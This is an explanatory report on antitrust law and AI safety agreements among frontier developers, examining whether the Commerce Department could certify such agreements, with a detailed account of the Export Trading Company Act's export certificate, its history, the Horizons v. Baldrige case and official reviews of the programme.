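# The Commerce Department and its AI testing center as antitrust certifier of AI safety agreements

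## What antitrust certification is and why AI companies want protection

Antitrust certification is an agency's advance decision that a particular agreement between companies meets a statutory test and so receives protection from antitrust law. It became relevant to artificial intelligence in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could cooperate on safety. If Congress granted such protection, someone would have to decide which agreements qualify. One candidate is the US Department of Commerce, which already certifies some export agreements, sets technical standards and tests advanced AI models. Commerce also has a duty to promote American industry, including AI companies, which raises the question of whether it could judge their agreements impartially.

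In this report, a safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers to share risk information, use common tests, or delay or limit a model for safety reasons. These are mainly "frontier" developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, and the Supreme Court has long held that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight, in an analysis of agreements to slow AI development, describes the two methods courts use to decide what is unreasonable.

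Courts treat some conduct as illegal "per se", without examining its effect on the market. This includes price fixing, bid rigging, dividing markets between competitors and limiting output when the agreement is "naked", meaning that its only purpose is to suppress competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They consider the nature of the restraint, its history and the companies' reasons for adopting it, and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of method often decides the case, because defendants can win under the rule of reason but have very little chance once a court has classed their agreement as a naked restraint.

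Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides alone to hold back a model has not violated it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) applies this requirement to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. A promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks the two companies might then have made an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

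The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the antitrust laws, but private parties can sue too. A private plaintiff who wins normally recovers treble damages, or three times the proven loss, so a business customer that proves a $50 million loss would collect $150 million. A large AI developer has many customers who might sue, so a friendly Justice Department removes only part of the risk.

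Felstead's case for legal protection rests more on this uncertainty than on an expectation that companies would lose. Even an agreement that would survive in court can take years to defend, and cautious lawyers may advise against it. It is hard to establish how often this has happened. Felstead points to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models together but used only models already on the market. They may have done so because work on unreleased models would have attracted regulators, though trade secrecy would also explain the choice.

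### Three kinds of safety agreement

Sharing threat information carries the least antitrust risk. One company tells the others about a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, or about an accident during testing, so that they can look for the same weakness. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress wrote an exemption for such sharing into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some research that AI companies might exchange, though he would prefer that Congress add AI expressly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement dealt with technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. A conversation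 about a dangerous model can easily move on to its release date, which the statement does not cover.

Common tests come next. Companies may run the same evaluations, try to break one another's models, or write a shared standard for what counts as a safe result. Competitors in many industries write standards together, and much of this work is harmless or useful. The risk is that the largest companies design a test that suits their own products, or one that a small rival cannot afford to run. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards and gave safety as the reason. (The Chamber is a business lobby, unconnected with the Commerce Department.)

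What happens after a failed test also matters. A test only measures a model if each company decides for itself how to respond to a bad result, but it limits output if the companies have promised one another not to release a model that fails. Holland & Knight describes a proposal for "capability checkpoints" that is near the boundary between the two. A model that could, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety certifications before its developer continued to train it or released it.

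Coordinated delay, in which competitors jointly postpone or limit the training or release of models, carries the most risk. In the version Felstead considers, a company whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and they all stop work on that type of model until adequate safeguards exist. Companies could also agree to cap the computing power used for training, or to restrict the use of AI systems to build better ones.

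A coordinated delay closely resembles a cartel. When producers agree to sell less, buyers have fewer alternatives and prices can rise, and no producer loses customers to the others because all of them hold back. Under a coordinated delay, customers wait longer for a better model and keep paying for the present ones, while no participant can use the interval to overtake the others. This relief from competition is what makes coordination attractive for safety, since a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, but it is also what makes a cartel profitable. Felstead, who thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, concedes that a court could readily see it as an output restriction, a type of agreement that the Supreme Court has placed among the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Act prohibits.

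Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety justification would save an agreement that a court had classed as a naked restraint. The firm expects a better reception for companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their development timelines independently. That arrangement, however, gives up the common timetable, which is the part that addresses the race. Even under the rule of reason, it is unclear how much safety would count, because courts weigh benefits to *competition*. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. One of the Chamber's experts read the decision as arguably barring antitrust agencies from weighing safety gains against competitive harm at all, and added that such balancing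 is beyond the agencies' expertise. Others on the same panel thought the rule of reason was adequate for legitimate cooperation. The Chamber neither names these experts nor counts their answers, so its page is better evidence that specialists disagree than of how many hold each view.

The best argument for legislation is that a court applying the Sherman Act may have to ignore an agreement's safety benefits. Congress can direct an official to weigh those benefits against the lost competition.

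### Four forms of legal comfort

Agency guidance is the mildest form. The Justice Department and the FTC publish a general account of how they will analyse a type of conduct, and companies decide whether they fit it. Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the agencies can withdraw it. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. By July 2026, the two agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One expert in the Chamber's later poll preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend guidance when the technology changes.

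For a business review letter, companies describe a specific proposal to the Justice Department, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC has a similar procedure, the advisory opinion. The answer is more useful to the companies than general guidance because officials have examined the actual agreement, but it gives no immunity. The Justice Department can change its mind, and a customer or an excluded rival can still sue for treble damages. Several of the Chamber's experts nevertheless favoured this route, and one asked for prompt replies.

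An exemption triggered by notice comes from Congress, so it binds private plaintiffs. The main example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture also face only actual damages instead of treble damages. No official has to approve the venture first. Felstead believes that well-drafted safety collaborations could fit the Act's broad definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect coordinated delay. He suggests that Congress amend it to cover output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

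Once protection depends on a demonstrable link to risk reduction, however, filing a notice is no longer enough, because somebody has to check the link. Under certification, companies submit their agreement to an agency, which grants or refuses protection after reviewing it against the test in the statute. Commerce already does this for exporters when it issues an Export Trade Certificate of Review, which requires the Justice Department's consent. A certificate can shield companies from private as well as government suits, to the extent the statute provides. The choice of certifier matters more as that protection grows, because a bad certificate does more damage than a bad letter. Customers who would otherwise have sued may lose some or all of their remedy.

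### The request of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an antitrust waiver in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 12 September 2026. He argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that companies should slow the growth of capabilities until safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some of the coordination among companies was "legally challenging", and a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express, in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes a more specific phrase, "a narrow waiver for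 certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise describes a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Permission to discuss a coordinated delay is much narrower than permission to carry one out, and none of these phrases names an agency that would grant either.

Not all the other companies agreed that they needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk, the Indian Express reported. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Current and former antitrust officials were also mostly sceptical. These positions conflict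 less than they appear to, because Lehane was speaking of conversations about safety, which carry little risk, while joint limits on development carry much more.

By November, Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would need no antitrust protection to obey a limit set by Congress, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers' own incentives had already failed. But in September Amodei had written that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Certification would matter mostly until such a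 law passed, or under a law that left the details of a limit to the companies.

### Commerce and its AI testing center

Commerce is the cabinet department responsible for American business and trade. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad and handles applications for the export certificate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, works on measurement and technical standards and houses the government's AI testing unit ("the center").

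The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The page also lists resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance in international standards among its tasks, but its duties do not include judging agreements between competitors.

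Having the Commerce Department certify AI safety agreements is an idea under discussion, not current law. The department's existing power to certify covers export trade, and bills that would change the law are pending in Congress.

Commerce has never certified a safety agreement, so the evidence about how it would do so is indirect. Statutes establish the department's powers, and its administrative and court record shows how it has used them, though only for exports. NIST's standards and the center's model tests are evidence of the technical skill a certifier needs, but they do not prove that the department would turn down a powerful applicant. Commerce's present interests in the AI industry can establish a motive for leniency, but only its decisions could show that it was lenient. Other agencies with a dual mandate to promote an industry and judge it have made lenient decisions, but about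 other industries and under other laws. The pending bills are evidence of what their sponsors want.

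## How the export certificate works in law

The *Act of October 8, 1982* (1982), better known as the Export Trading Company Act, gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to certify joint export activity. Title III contains the rules for the certificate. Section 301 lets the Secretary issue certificates, and advise and assist anyone who wants one, "to promote and encourage export trade". The law therefore gives the Commerce Department the roles of both promoter and certifier. It helps companies prepare their applications and then decides whether to approve them, although it needs the Justice Department's consent to do so.

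### Who may apply, and with what

Almost any American person or business may apply, including a resident individual, a company, a trade association or a local government body. A foreign company cannot apply, but its American subsidiary can. A foreign company can also gain protection as a named member of an American applicant's certificate. Applying is voluntary, and an exporter that thinks its conduct is lawful can go ahead without a certificate and accept the ordinary antitrust risk.

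Suppose four American pump makers want to sell together in Brazil at common prices. The regulations in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act* require them to name their owners and any directors with ties to other pump businesses. They must give their domestic and export sales for the past two fiscal years and estimate what all companies together sell in the United States. They must describe exactly what they want to do in Brazil and identify the antitrust concern that each activity raises. They must disclose any planned exchange of information about American prices or production, even if they are not seeking protection for it. Finally, they must state whether they expect the pumps to come back to the United States.

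Commerce staff guide applicants through the form for free. In its written instructions, the International Trade Administration advises applicants to "be creative" in listing activities, including ones never certified before, and to describe their export markets as "world-wide" so that they won't need an amendment when they enter a new one. Few adjudicators coach applicants to ask for the widest protection available, though the advice is sensible for an export office to give, and clear applications also help the reviewers.

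### From application to decision

Commerce has five working days to decide whether an application is complete. If it takes no action, the application counts as submitted on the sixth day. Within seven days of submission, Commerce must send Justice a copy and any other relevant information it holds, such as the applicants' market share. Within ten days it must send a notice to the *Federal Register*, the government's official daily journal, naming the applicants and summarising their plans. Anyone may comment within twenty days of publication, and Justice also receives the comments.

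Commerce must decide within 90 days of submission. By day 60, it must give Justice a proposed certificate. If Justice objects, it must do so with reasons by day 80, and Commerce can then revise the certificate to Justice's satisfaction or refuse the application. Days that the applicants spend gathering missing information requested by either department don't count toward these deadlines, and Commerce may take another 30 days if the applicants agree. Companies with a pressing reason, such as a bidding deadline, can ask for a decision in 45 days, but the departments seldom allow it. Commerce must always wait at least 30 days after the public notice before issuing a certificate.

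Justice can veto a certificate by refusing to concur, but under the regulations Commerce may treat Justice's silence as consent if Justice received the proposed certificate on time and did not respond by its deadline. Commerce can therefore issue a certificate without any positive finding by the antitrust authorities. The Act required Justice's concurrence in the regulations too, so Justice agreed to this rule.

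The applicants must show that their conduct meets four standards. If they do, Commerce must issue the certificate, whatever it thinks of the venture. If Commerce refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicants have thirty days to request reconsideration. Commerce needs the Justice Department's consent to reverse its refusal. Companies risk little by applying, because they can ask for their documents back and nobody may use the refusal as evidence against them in an antitrust case.

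Either department can attach conditions. According to the International Trade Administration's guidelines on applying the Act, the usual condition for competitors is a ban on intentionally exchanging sensitive business information except as the certificate expressly allows.

The holder must report relevant changes promptly and file an annual report within 45 days of each anniversary of the certificate. Commerce passes the annual report to Justice. A holder that wants to do something new applies for an amendment, which goes through the same review. An approved amendment takes effect from the date of the application, so it also covers what the holder did while waiting.

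Justice's position is stronger on revocation. If either department concludes that the conduct no longer meets the standards, Commerce must revoke or modify the certificate, and the text makes no exception for cases where Commerce disagrees. The holder has thirty days to answer the charges, and the regulations treat a failure to answer as an admission. But Justice has less power than usual to gather evidence. It cannot issue a civil investigative demand (a compulsory request for documents or testimony) to a certificate holder that is the target of its investigation. It must rely on Commerce to request the information, although Commerce can revoke the certificate of a holder that does not comply.

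### The four standards

All four standards concern harm inside the United States or to other American exporters. None of them protects the Brazilian buyers, who may pay more because four suppliers have stopped competing for their business.

The first standard rules out a substantial lessening of competition or restraint of trade within the United States. Fixing a price for Brazil does not by itself restrain American trade, but if the pump makers share their American production plans to set that price, they could use the same information to hold back supply at home. The departments first treat the group as if its members had merged. In the guidelines' example, four participants with a combined share of 20 percent, in a market of about twenty equal companies, raise no serious concern. In a more concentrated market, the departments also consider factors such as how easily new suppliers can enter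 and whether the participants have coordinated prices before. The first standard also rules out a substantial restraint on a competitor's exports, so the group would fail if it took control of an indispensable port terminal and shut out another American pump maker.

Under the second standard, the conduct must not "unreasonably enhance, stabilize, or depress" American prices for the type of goods exported. A large Brazilian order might leave fewer pumps for American buyers and push up the price. The departments would accept that as a legitimate response to foreign demand, but they would refuse a certificate if the group exported pumps to create a shortage at home. The International Trade Administration expects unreasonable price effects to be rare.

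The third standard forbids unfair methods of competition against other American exporters of the same type of goods. The group could not press Brazilian distributors to boycott a smaller American pump maker, but it could win that company's customers with a better offer, because taking sales from a competitor is not in itself unfair. Conduct that substantially restrains a rival's exports would probably fail both this standard and the first.

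Under the fourth standard, the conduct must not include any act that the applicants could reasonably expect to lead to the sale of the exported goods in the United States. The group could fail this standard if it sold pumps to a Mexican wholesaler that regularly trucked them back to Texas. In practice, the departments ask whether such sales could have a substantial effect on the American market, although the standard itself contains no such qualification. They also do not count pumps that a foreign manufacturer builds into another machine before shipping it to the United States.

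### What the holder gains and what survives

While the certificate is in force, federal and state authorities cannot prosecute or sue its holder under antitrust law or state unfair competition law for the conduct the certificate specifies. The one exception is that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

Private parties also lose the ordinary antitrust suit over certified conduct, but Congress gave them a narrower one. Anyone injured by the conduct may sue on the ground that it fails one of the four standards. A successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction and recovers actual damages with interest, plus legal costs. A customer that lost $50 million would therefore recover that sum plus interest and costs, not treble damages.

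The suit is also harder to bring. The plaintiff must file within two years of learning that the conduct fails the standards, and no later than four years after the claim arises. The court presumes that conduct within a certificate's terms meets the standards, so the plaintiff must prove otherwise. If the court finds that the conduct meets them, the plaintiff must pay the certificate holder's defence costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee. In an ordinary antitrust case, a losing plaintiff does not normally pay the other side's lawyers. A customer with a modest loss and an uncertain case might reasonably decide not to sue. Congress wanted to discourage weak suits, but these rules also make it harder for private parties to correct the departments' mistakes.

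The certificate protects only the people and companies it names, and only for the conduct it describes. If the pump makers begin to fix prices in Ohio, they face criminal prosecution and treble damages like anyone else. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the beginning to the extent of the fraud. American certificates give no immunity from foreign competition law, so Brazilian authorities could still take action against the group.

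The public can read a certificate, but the information applicants submitted to get it is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials may not disclose confidential business information if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it. Exceptions include requests from Congress, court proceedings under protective orders, and cases where the Secretary considers disclosure necessary to reach a decision. A competitor who objects during the comment period may therefore know what the group plans to do but not see the market figures the departments will use to judge the plan.

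The competitor can also go to court. "Any person aggrieved" by the grant or refusal of a certificate has thirty days to ask a federal district court to set the decision aside as erroneous. The record before the court includes the information that bore on the decision, Commerce's reasons and Justice's response. Revocations and modifications can be challenged the same way, but the Act bars review of any other decision, including one to leave a certificate in force. A competitor that discovers the harm five years after the grant therefore could not ask a court to make Commerce act and would have to sue the holder.

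### Why Congress chose Commerce and added Justice

An older antitrust exemption, the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, already allowed American competitors to form export associations under FTC oversight. By 1976 these associations accounted for only about 1.5 percent of American exports (Golden and Kolb 1983, *Export Trading Company Act of 1982*). The exemption did not cover services, and courts had left its limits unclear. In 1949, a federal court ruled against an association of alkali producers that had divided world markets with foreign companies. A year later, another court allowed abrasives manufacturers with four-fifths of the American export trade in their products to sell through a single company at fixed prices and quotas. Supporters of a new law thought exporters needed to know in advance whether their arrangements were legal.

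The agencies disagreed about whether antitrust law was a problem. Justice held that export associations needed no exemption for their normal activities, because those activities affected only foreign markets. An FTC official thought that without an exemption some price fixing and market division abroad could be illegal. Commerce strongly supported the legislation, and when President Reagan signed it, the department predicted more than $11 billion in additional exports and 350,000 jobs. However, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige had testified that his department did not need a new agency to promote export trading (Garvey 1983, *Exports, Banking and Antitrust*).

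The Senate passed an early version by 77 votes to 0 in September 1980. It died in the House, partly because members of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on monopolies thought it raised serious antitrust issues and too little time remained to consider them. The Senate passed a new bill by 93 to 0 in April 1981. Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, preferred to narrow the Sherman Act so that it would cover export activity only if the activity directly and substantially affected American commerce or a competitor's exports. Companies would have judged their own conduct against that test, without a new exemption or a certifying agency. In its report on a later version, the U.S. House of Representatives (1982) described the test as a straightforward clarification of existing law.

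In late summer 1982 the House passed a bill that Golden and Kolb call "substantially the same" as the Senate's. The two chambers settled the remaining differences on 1 October, and the President signed the Act a week later.

The final Act adopted both approaches. Title III created the certificate, and Title IV limited the reach of the Sherman Act over exports. The choice of Commerce to issue the certificate follows from the findings in Title I, the U.S. Congress' *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1982) proper, which describe the department as responsible for developing and promoting American exports. Title I also directs Commerce to set up an office to encourage export trading companies "to the greatest extent feasible". Supporters also had reason to avoid the antitrust agencies, because some commentators had accused officials at both Justice and the FTC of being hostile to the 1918 exemption.

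The members of Congress who reconciled the two bills intended the four standards to cover "the full range of the antitrust laws", which Justice enforced and Commerce did not. Requiring Justice's concurrence let exporters deal with a sympathetic department while the antitrust authorities kept the power to refuse. This is an inference from the Act's findings and the antitrust concerns that had stopped the 1980 bill, but it explains both why Commerce issued the certificates and why Justice had to concur.

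Some critics thought the law would be too lenient, and others thought it would be too strict. James Rahl, a law professor, told a House subcommittee in March 1981 that an earlier version would encourage American companies to form cartels and to join foreign ones. He feared that a cartel that had divided up markets in the rest of the world might secretly extend the arrangement to the United States.

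*Missing the Boat on Export Trading Companies* (Abbott 1982) made nearly the opposite complaint, calling Title III a "regulatory quagmire" that offered little protection in return for supervision and reporting. Abbott was a Justice Department attorney writing in his own name. He noted that private parties ordinarily could not sue over unfair methods of competition, because only the FTC could enforce that ban. The third standard let them sue certificate holders, who therefore faced a claim that other exporters did not. He also thought companies might invent claims of unfairness to block a rival's application. Abbott was right about the additional claim, but he gave little weight to the removal of treble damages, a large saving for a losing defendant.

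Garvey, who had been counsel to the House subcommittee on monopolies, worried about delay and about the cost to small exporters, the companies that Congress most wanted to help. He also saw a danger in Commerce's dual mandate. A department that promoted trading companies, referred customers to them and gave them antitrust protection might assume that it had to favour large ones. The programme had only just begun, so he had few decisions on which to test this fear.

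### Why the Act stops at exports

An application must specify "conduct limited to export trade". Section 311 defines export trade as commerce in goods or services exported, or in the course of being exported, from the United States to a foreign nation. The departments check whether the conduct fits this definition before applying the four standards.

The definition does not exclude AI. Services under the Act include "informational and any other data-based services", and the International Trade Administration treats a licence to use American technology abroad as an export. For example, several American developers could plausibly seek a certificate to jointly sell access to their models to foreign hospitals.

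A safety agreement about models sold in the United States is not limited to export trade. If three developers agree not to release a model until it passes a common test, they withhold it from customers in Ohio as well as in France. An agreement to postpone training has a similar problem, because the guidelines do not ordinarily count production in the United States as export trade, even when the product is going abroad. A certificate could cover at most the export part of such an agreement, and American customers could still sue for treble damages over the rest. Even if the definition of export trade were wider, an agreement that keeps a model off the American market would very likely fail the first standard, because it restrains trade within the United States.

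The developers might try to certify a delay in releasing a model only in foreign markets. The four standards could conceivably permit this, because they do not protect foreign customers, but it would be an odd use of a law intended to increase exports. It would also do little for safety, since the model would still be on sale at home.

The standards also do not allow officials to consider safety benefits. Commerce and Justice ask whether an export agreement will cause certain kinds of harm to American competition, and they do not weigh that harm against a benefit to the public. A coordinated delay plainly restrains American trade, so an official certifying one would have to decide whether the reduction in risk justified the restraint. Title III gives Commerce neither the authority to make that judgement nor experience in making it.

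## What four decades of export certificates show

Commerce issued its first export certificates in October 1983, about a year after the Act became law. By 1 October 1985 it had certified 57 companies and refused no applications. These figures come from *Export Promotion* (1986), a review for a House subcommittee by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), the investigative arm of Congress.

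### Issued, refused and revoked

A certifier that never refuses may be lenient, but companies could also leave before Commerce reached a decision. Many withdrew their applications or had them returned as incomplete. Commerce told GAO that most companies with incomplete applications gave up because they had no antitrust problem to solve. They did not sell competing products or did not want to set prices with anyone else. The early screening therefore seems mainly to have removed companies that did not need a certificate. Officials may also have persuaded some applicants to drop harmful plans and withdraw, but GAO gave no examples.

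There appears to be no public count of refusals after 1985. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company* page claims that certificates have covered more than 2,000 companies, which export over $20 billion of goods and services a year under the programme. It does not give the number of certificates in force, refused or revoked. One certificate can protect many members (the first 57 covered 230 companies and individuals), so covering 2,000 companies could have taken a few hundred decisions or fewer.

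Commerce has at least begun proceedings to revoke one certificate, which the International Trade Administration announced in February 1997 in *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (1997). The notice does not prove that officials had found harm to competition, because Commerce can also revoke a certificate when its holder fails to supply information.

Commerce's paperwork filings give a rough idea of demand for certificates. A federal agency that wants to collect information from the public must estimate how many people will respond and how long they will take. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (1998) estimated 30 respondents at 32 hours each, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency information collection activities* (2002) repeated the figure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2005) estimated 12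 respondents, and the International Trade Administration (2018) expected nine. These are forecasts, not counts of completed applications, but they suggest that demand was low and falling.

There were probably about 76 certificates in force, based on the hours in the 2018 filing, though Commerce did not publish that number itself. The filing gives a total of 440 hours, with 32 hours for an application and two for an annual report. Nine applications would take 288 hours, leaving 152 hours for 76 annual reports, and every certificate holder must file one. The programme was still active in 2025, when the department was considering a request to amend a certificate, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Department Eyes Update to Export Trade Certificate Review* (2025).

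In the mid-1980s, the office that handled applications had 17 staff and a budget of about $750,000. For each application, it prepared a report on the industry, an economic analysis and a legal opinion. Its director then recommended whether the Secretary should issue the certificate. The office also encouraged companies to form export trading companies, and it had taken part in 49 conferences to publicise the Act. Garvey's worry about Commerce's dual mandate therefore applied within this office, because the staff who recruited exporters also assessed their applications.

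### Who holds certificates, and for what

The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ* lists trade associations, farm cooperatives, export intermediaries and bodies linked to states, counties and ports as certificate holders. Most holders are not large manufacturers. Early holders included catfish and rice exporters, and members of four associations formed under the 1918 exemption, which sold cherries, wood chips, soda ash and textile machinery. Commerce told GAO that 24 of the first certificates mainly covered arrangements among competitors, such as fixing export prices or dividing customers. Another 31 mainly covered exclusive deals between an exporter and its suppliers or foreign distributors, which usually raise less serious antitrust concerns.

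A certificate can be very broad. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2008) describes one that Commerce issued in July 2008 to Global Trade International, a company that exports other firms' goods. It covers all products and services in every country except the United States, and it has no expiry date. The company may set export prices, divide foreign markets among its suppliers and decide which supplier fills each order. It may also ask an individual supplier about its stocks and near-term production to find out what is available for export.

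In return, the company may not tell one supplier about another's costs, output, capacity, domestic prices or American business plans, unless the information is already generally available. It must also supply documents when Commerce requests them for itself or the Attorney General. Officials could hardly have measured market shares for every product an exporter might handle. American customers must therefore be protected mainly by the ban on passing information between suppliers, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the company obeys it.

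The notice describes only what Commerce approved, so it cannot show whether Justice narrowed the company's application. The record of a 1980s court case is more useful because it includes the request, the staff analysis and the final certificate.

### Horizons v. Baldrige

Chlor/Alkali Producers International was a joint venture of four large chemical companies: B.F. Goodrich, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Occidental Chemical and Vulcan Materials. In November 1984, it applied for a certificate to sell chlorine and caustic soda abroad. The companies wanted to set export prices and quantities together and to divide foreign markets. They asked for a fast decision so they could bid for contracts in Australia. Commerce was willing, but Justice found it could not finish its review in time, and the companies withdrew the request for a fast decision.

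Commerce issued the certificate on 25 January 1985, five days before its deadline. The agencies had rejected one proposal, which would have let the venture buy from outside producers. The certificate required a lawyer to attend and keep a full record whenever the members discussed matters such as prices, sales or contracts. The members could not discuss their domestic prices or output at all, and they could not admit a new member unless Commerce amended the certificate. The court record does not show which of these conditions Commerce imposed at Justice's request.

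Two small companies in the chemicals trade, Horizons International and Kenchem, sued a month later. Horizons resold chlorine and caustic soda, and its sales had never exceeded $20 million a year. Kenchem advised traders, including Horizons. The two companies alleged that the four producers were continuing a conspiracy to fix American prices and boycott traders, who tended to undercut the producers. They feared the certificate would give the producers an excuse to meet. The industry had a long history of antitrust cases, including the 1949 ruling against the alkali exporters, and a predecessor of Occidental had been among the companies prosecuted.

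Part of the dispute concerned the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so a market of five equal companies scores 2,000. Under its merger guidelines at the time, the Justice Department was likely to challenge a merger that added more than 50 points in a market above 1,800. Commerce's staff calculated a score of 1,923 for caustic soda and 2,248 for chlorine. A merger of the four companies would have added about 140 points for caustic soda and just over 90 for chlorine.

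The staff recommended approval anyway. The four companies had a combined share of 14 percent for caustic soda and 11 percent for chlorine, and they sold to large, sophisticated buyers. They would have needed other producers' help to raise American prices. An export venture is also less dangerous than a merger, because its members are supposed to keep competing at home.

The trial court's decision, *Horizons International, Inc. v. Baldridge* (Katz 1986), found this reasoning inadequate and set the certificate aside. Judge Katz thought the other producers might well have helped, because the industry had a record of price fixing. The agencies had considered the old court orders only as a possible legal obstacle, not as a sign of how the companies might behave in future. He also could not understand why the certificate covered chlorine, since exports made up about one percent of chlorine sales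 and the venture had acknowledged that it did not expect to export any. He told the agencies to consider whether the companies had included chlorine as a cover for collusion at home.

Katz also quoted a remark from Commerce's file that the department regarded the certificate as especially important because it was a significant use of the Act by "major, well-known U.S. companies". The remark shows that officials saw a promotional benefit in approving the venture, but it does not prove that they approved it for publicity. The staff's analysis was detailed and the conditions were strict, so the file is better evidence of mixed motives than of carelessness.

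The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed the decision a year later and upheld the certificate. Gibbons (1987), in *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige*, held that a court could overturn Commerce's decision only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and had to judge it on the information Commerce had at the time. Horizons and Kenchem had sent no comments during the review, so the testimony they later collected about price fixing did not count. Katz had thought it understandable that the agencies missed this evidence, given the short deadlines. Gibbons agreed, but concluded that a judge could not undermine those deadlines by ordering the agencies to start again with a different record.

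Gibbons found Commerce's explanation "carefully reasoned" on the evidence that remained. One member was already exporting chlorine, and another hoped to develop a market for it. The old court orders applied only within the United States, and the staff had concluded that the orders did not forbid the certified conduct. Gibbons also excused a comment period that lasted eighteen days instead of twenty.

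The two judges also disagreed about the role of Justice, which Congress had added as a safeguard on Commerce's judgement. Katz thought that Justice's access to the application and its power to set conditions made it more than a rubber stamp. Gibbons called its role in this decision "de minimis", or negligible. Justice had slowed the review, but it had sent no written recommendation, and Commerce had treated its silence as concurrence. Even for the most closely examined certificate of the programme's early years, Justice left no reasoning of its own for a court or a competitor to examine.

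The ruling therefore gives Commerce considerable deference. It shows that the department could write a defensible analysis within 90 days, but not that the analysis was correct. The traders could still have sued the venture itself. Gibbons explained that a court in such a case would hear new evidence and owe Commerce no special deference beyond the presumption in the certificate holder's favour.

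### What the official reviews measured

GAO interviewed officials, banks and 23 certificate holders, all of them small. It chose the companies based on its resources and judgement, not at random. Nineteen of them said they had antitrust concerns. Many reported a measurable increase in exports, but only two of the 13 that gave a definite answer about their trade volume had done as well as they expected. Several blamed the strong dollar.

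More than half of those that answered reported other benefits, such as publicity and credibility. One company official spoke of a Commerce "seal of approval". Customers evidently treated certificates as recommendations, although they were never meant to be. The certificate for Global Trade International even includes an express statement that the government does not endorse the company's business plans.

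GAO concluded that antitrust law might have been a smaller barrier to exports than Congress had supposed. The director of a federation of small exporters told GAO that most of his members had market shares too small to worry about. Other companies may have relied on Title IV, which required no application. Commerce's explanation was that the process was new and companies hesitated to hand over confidential data until they knew it was worthwhile. But expected applications fell later, when the programme was two decades old, which is evidence against novelty as the main reason.

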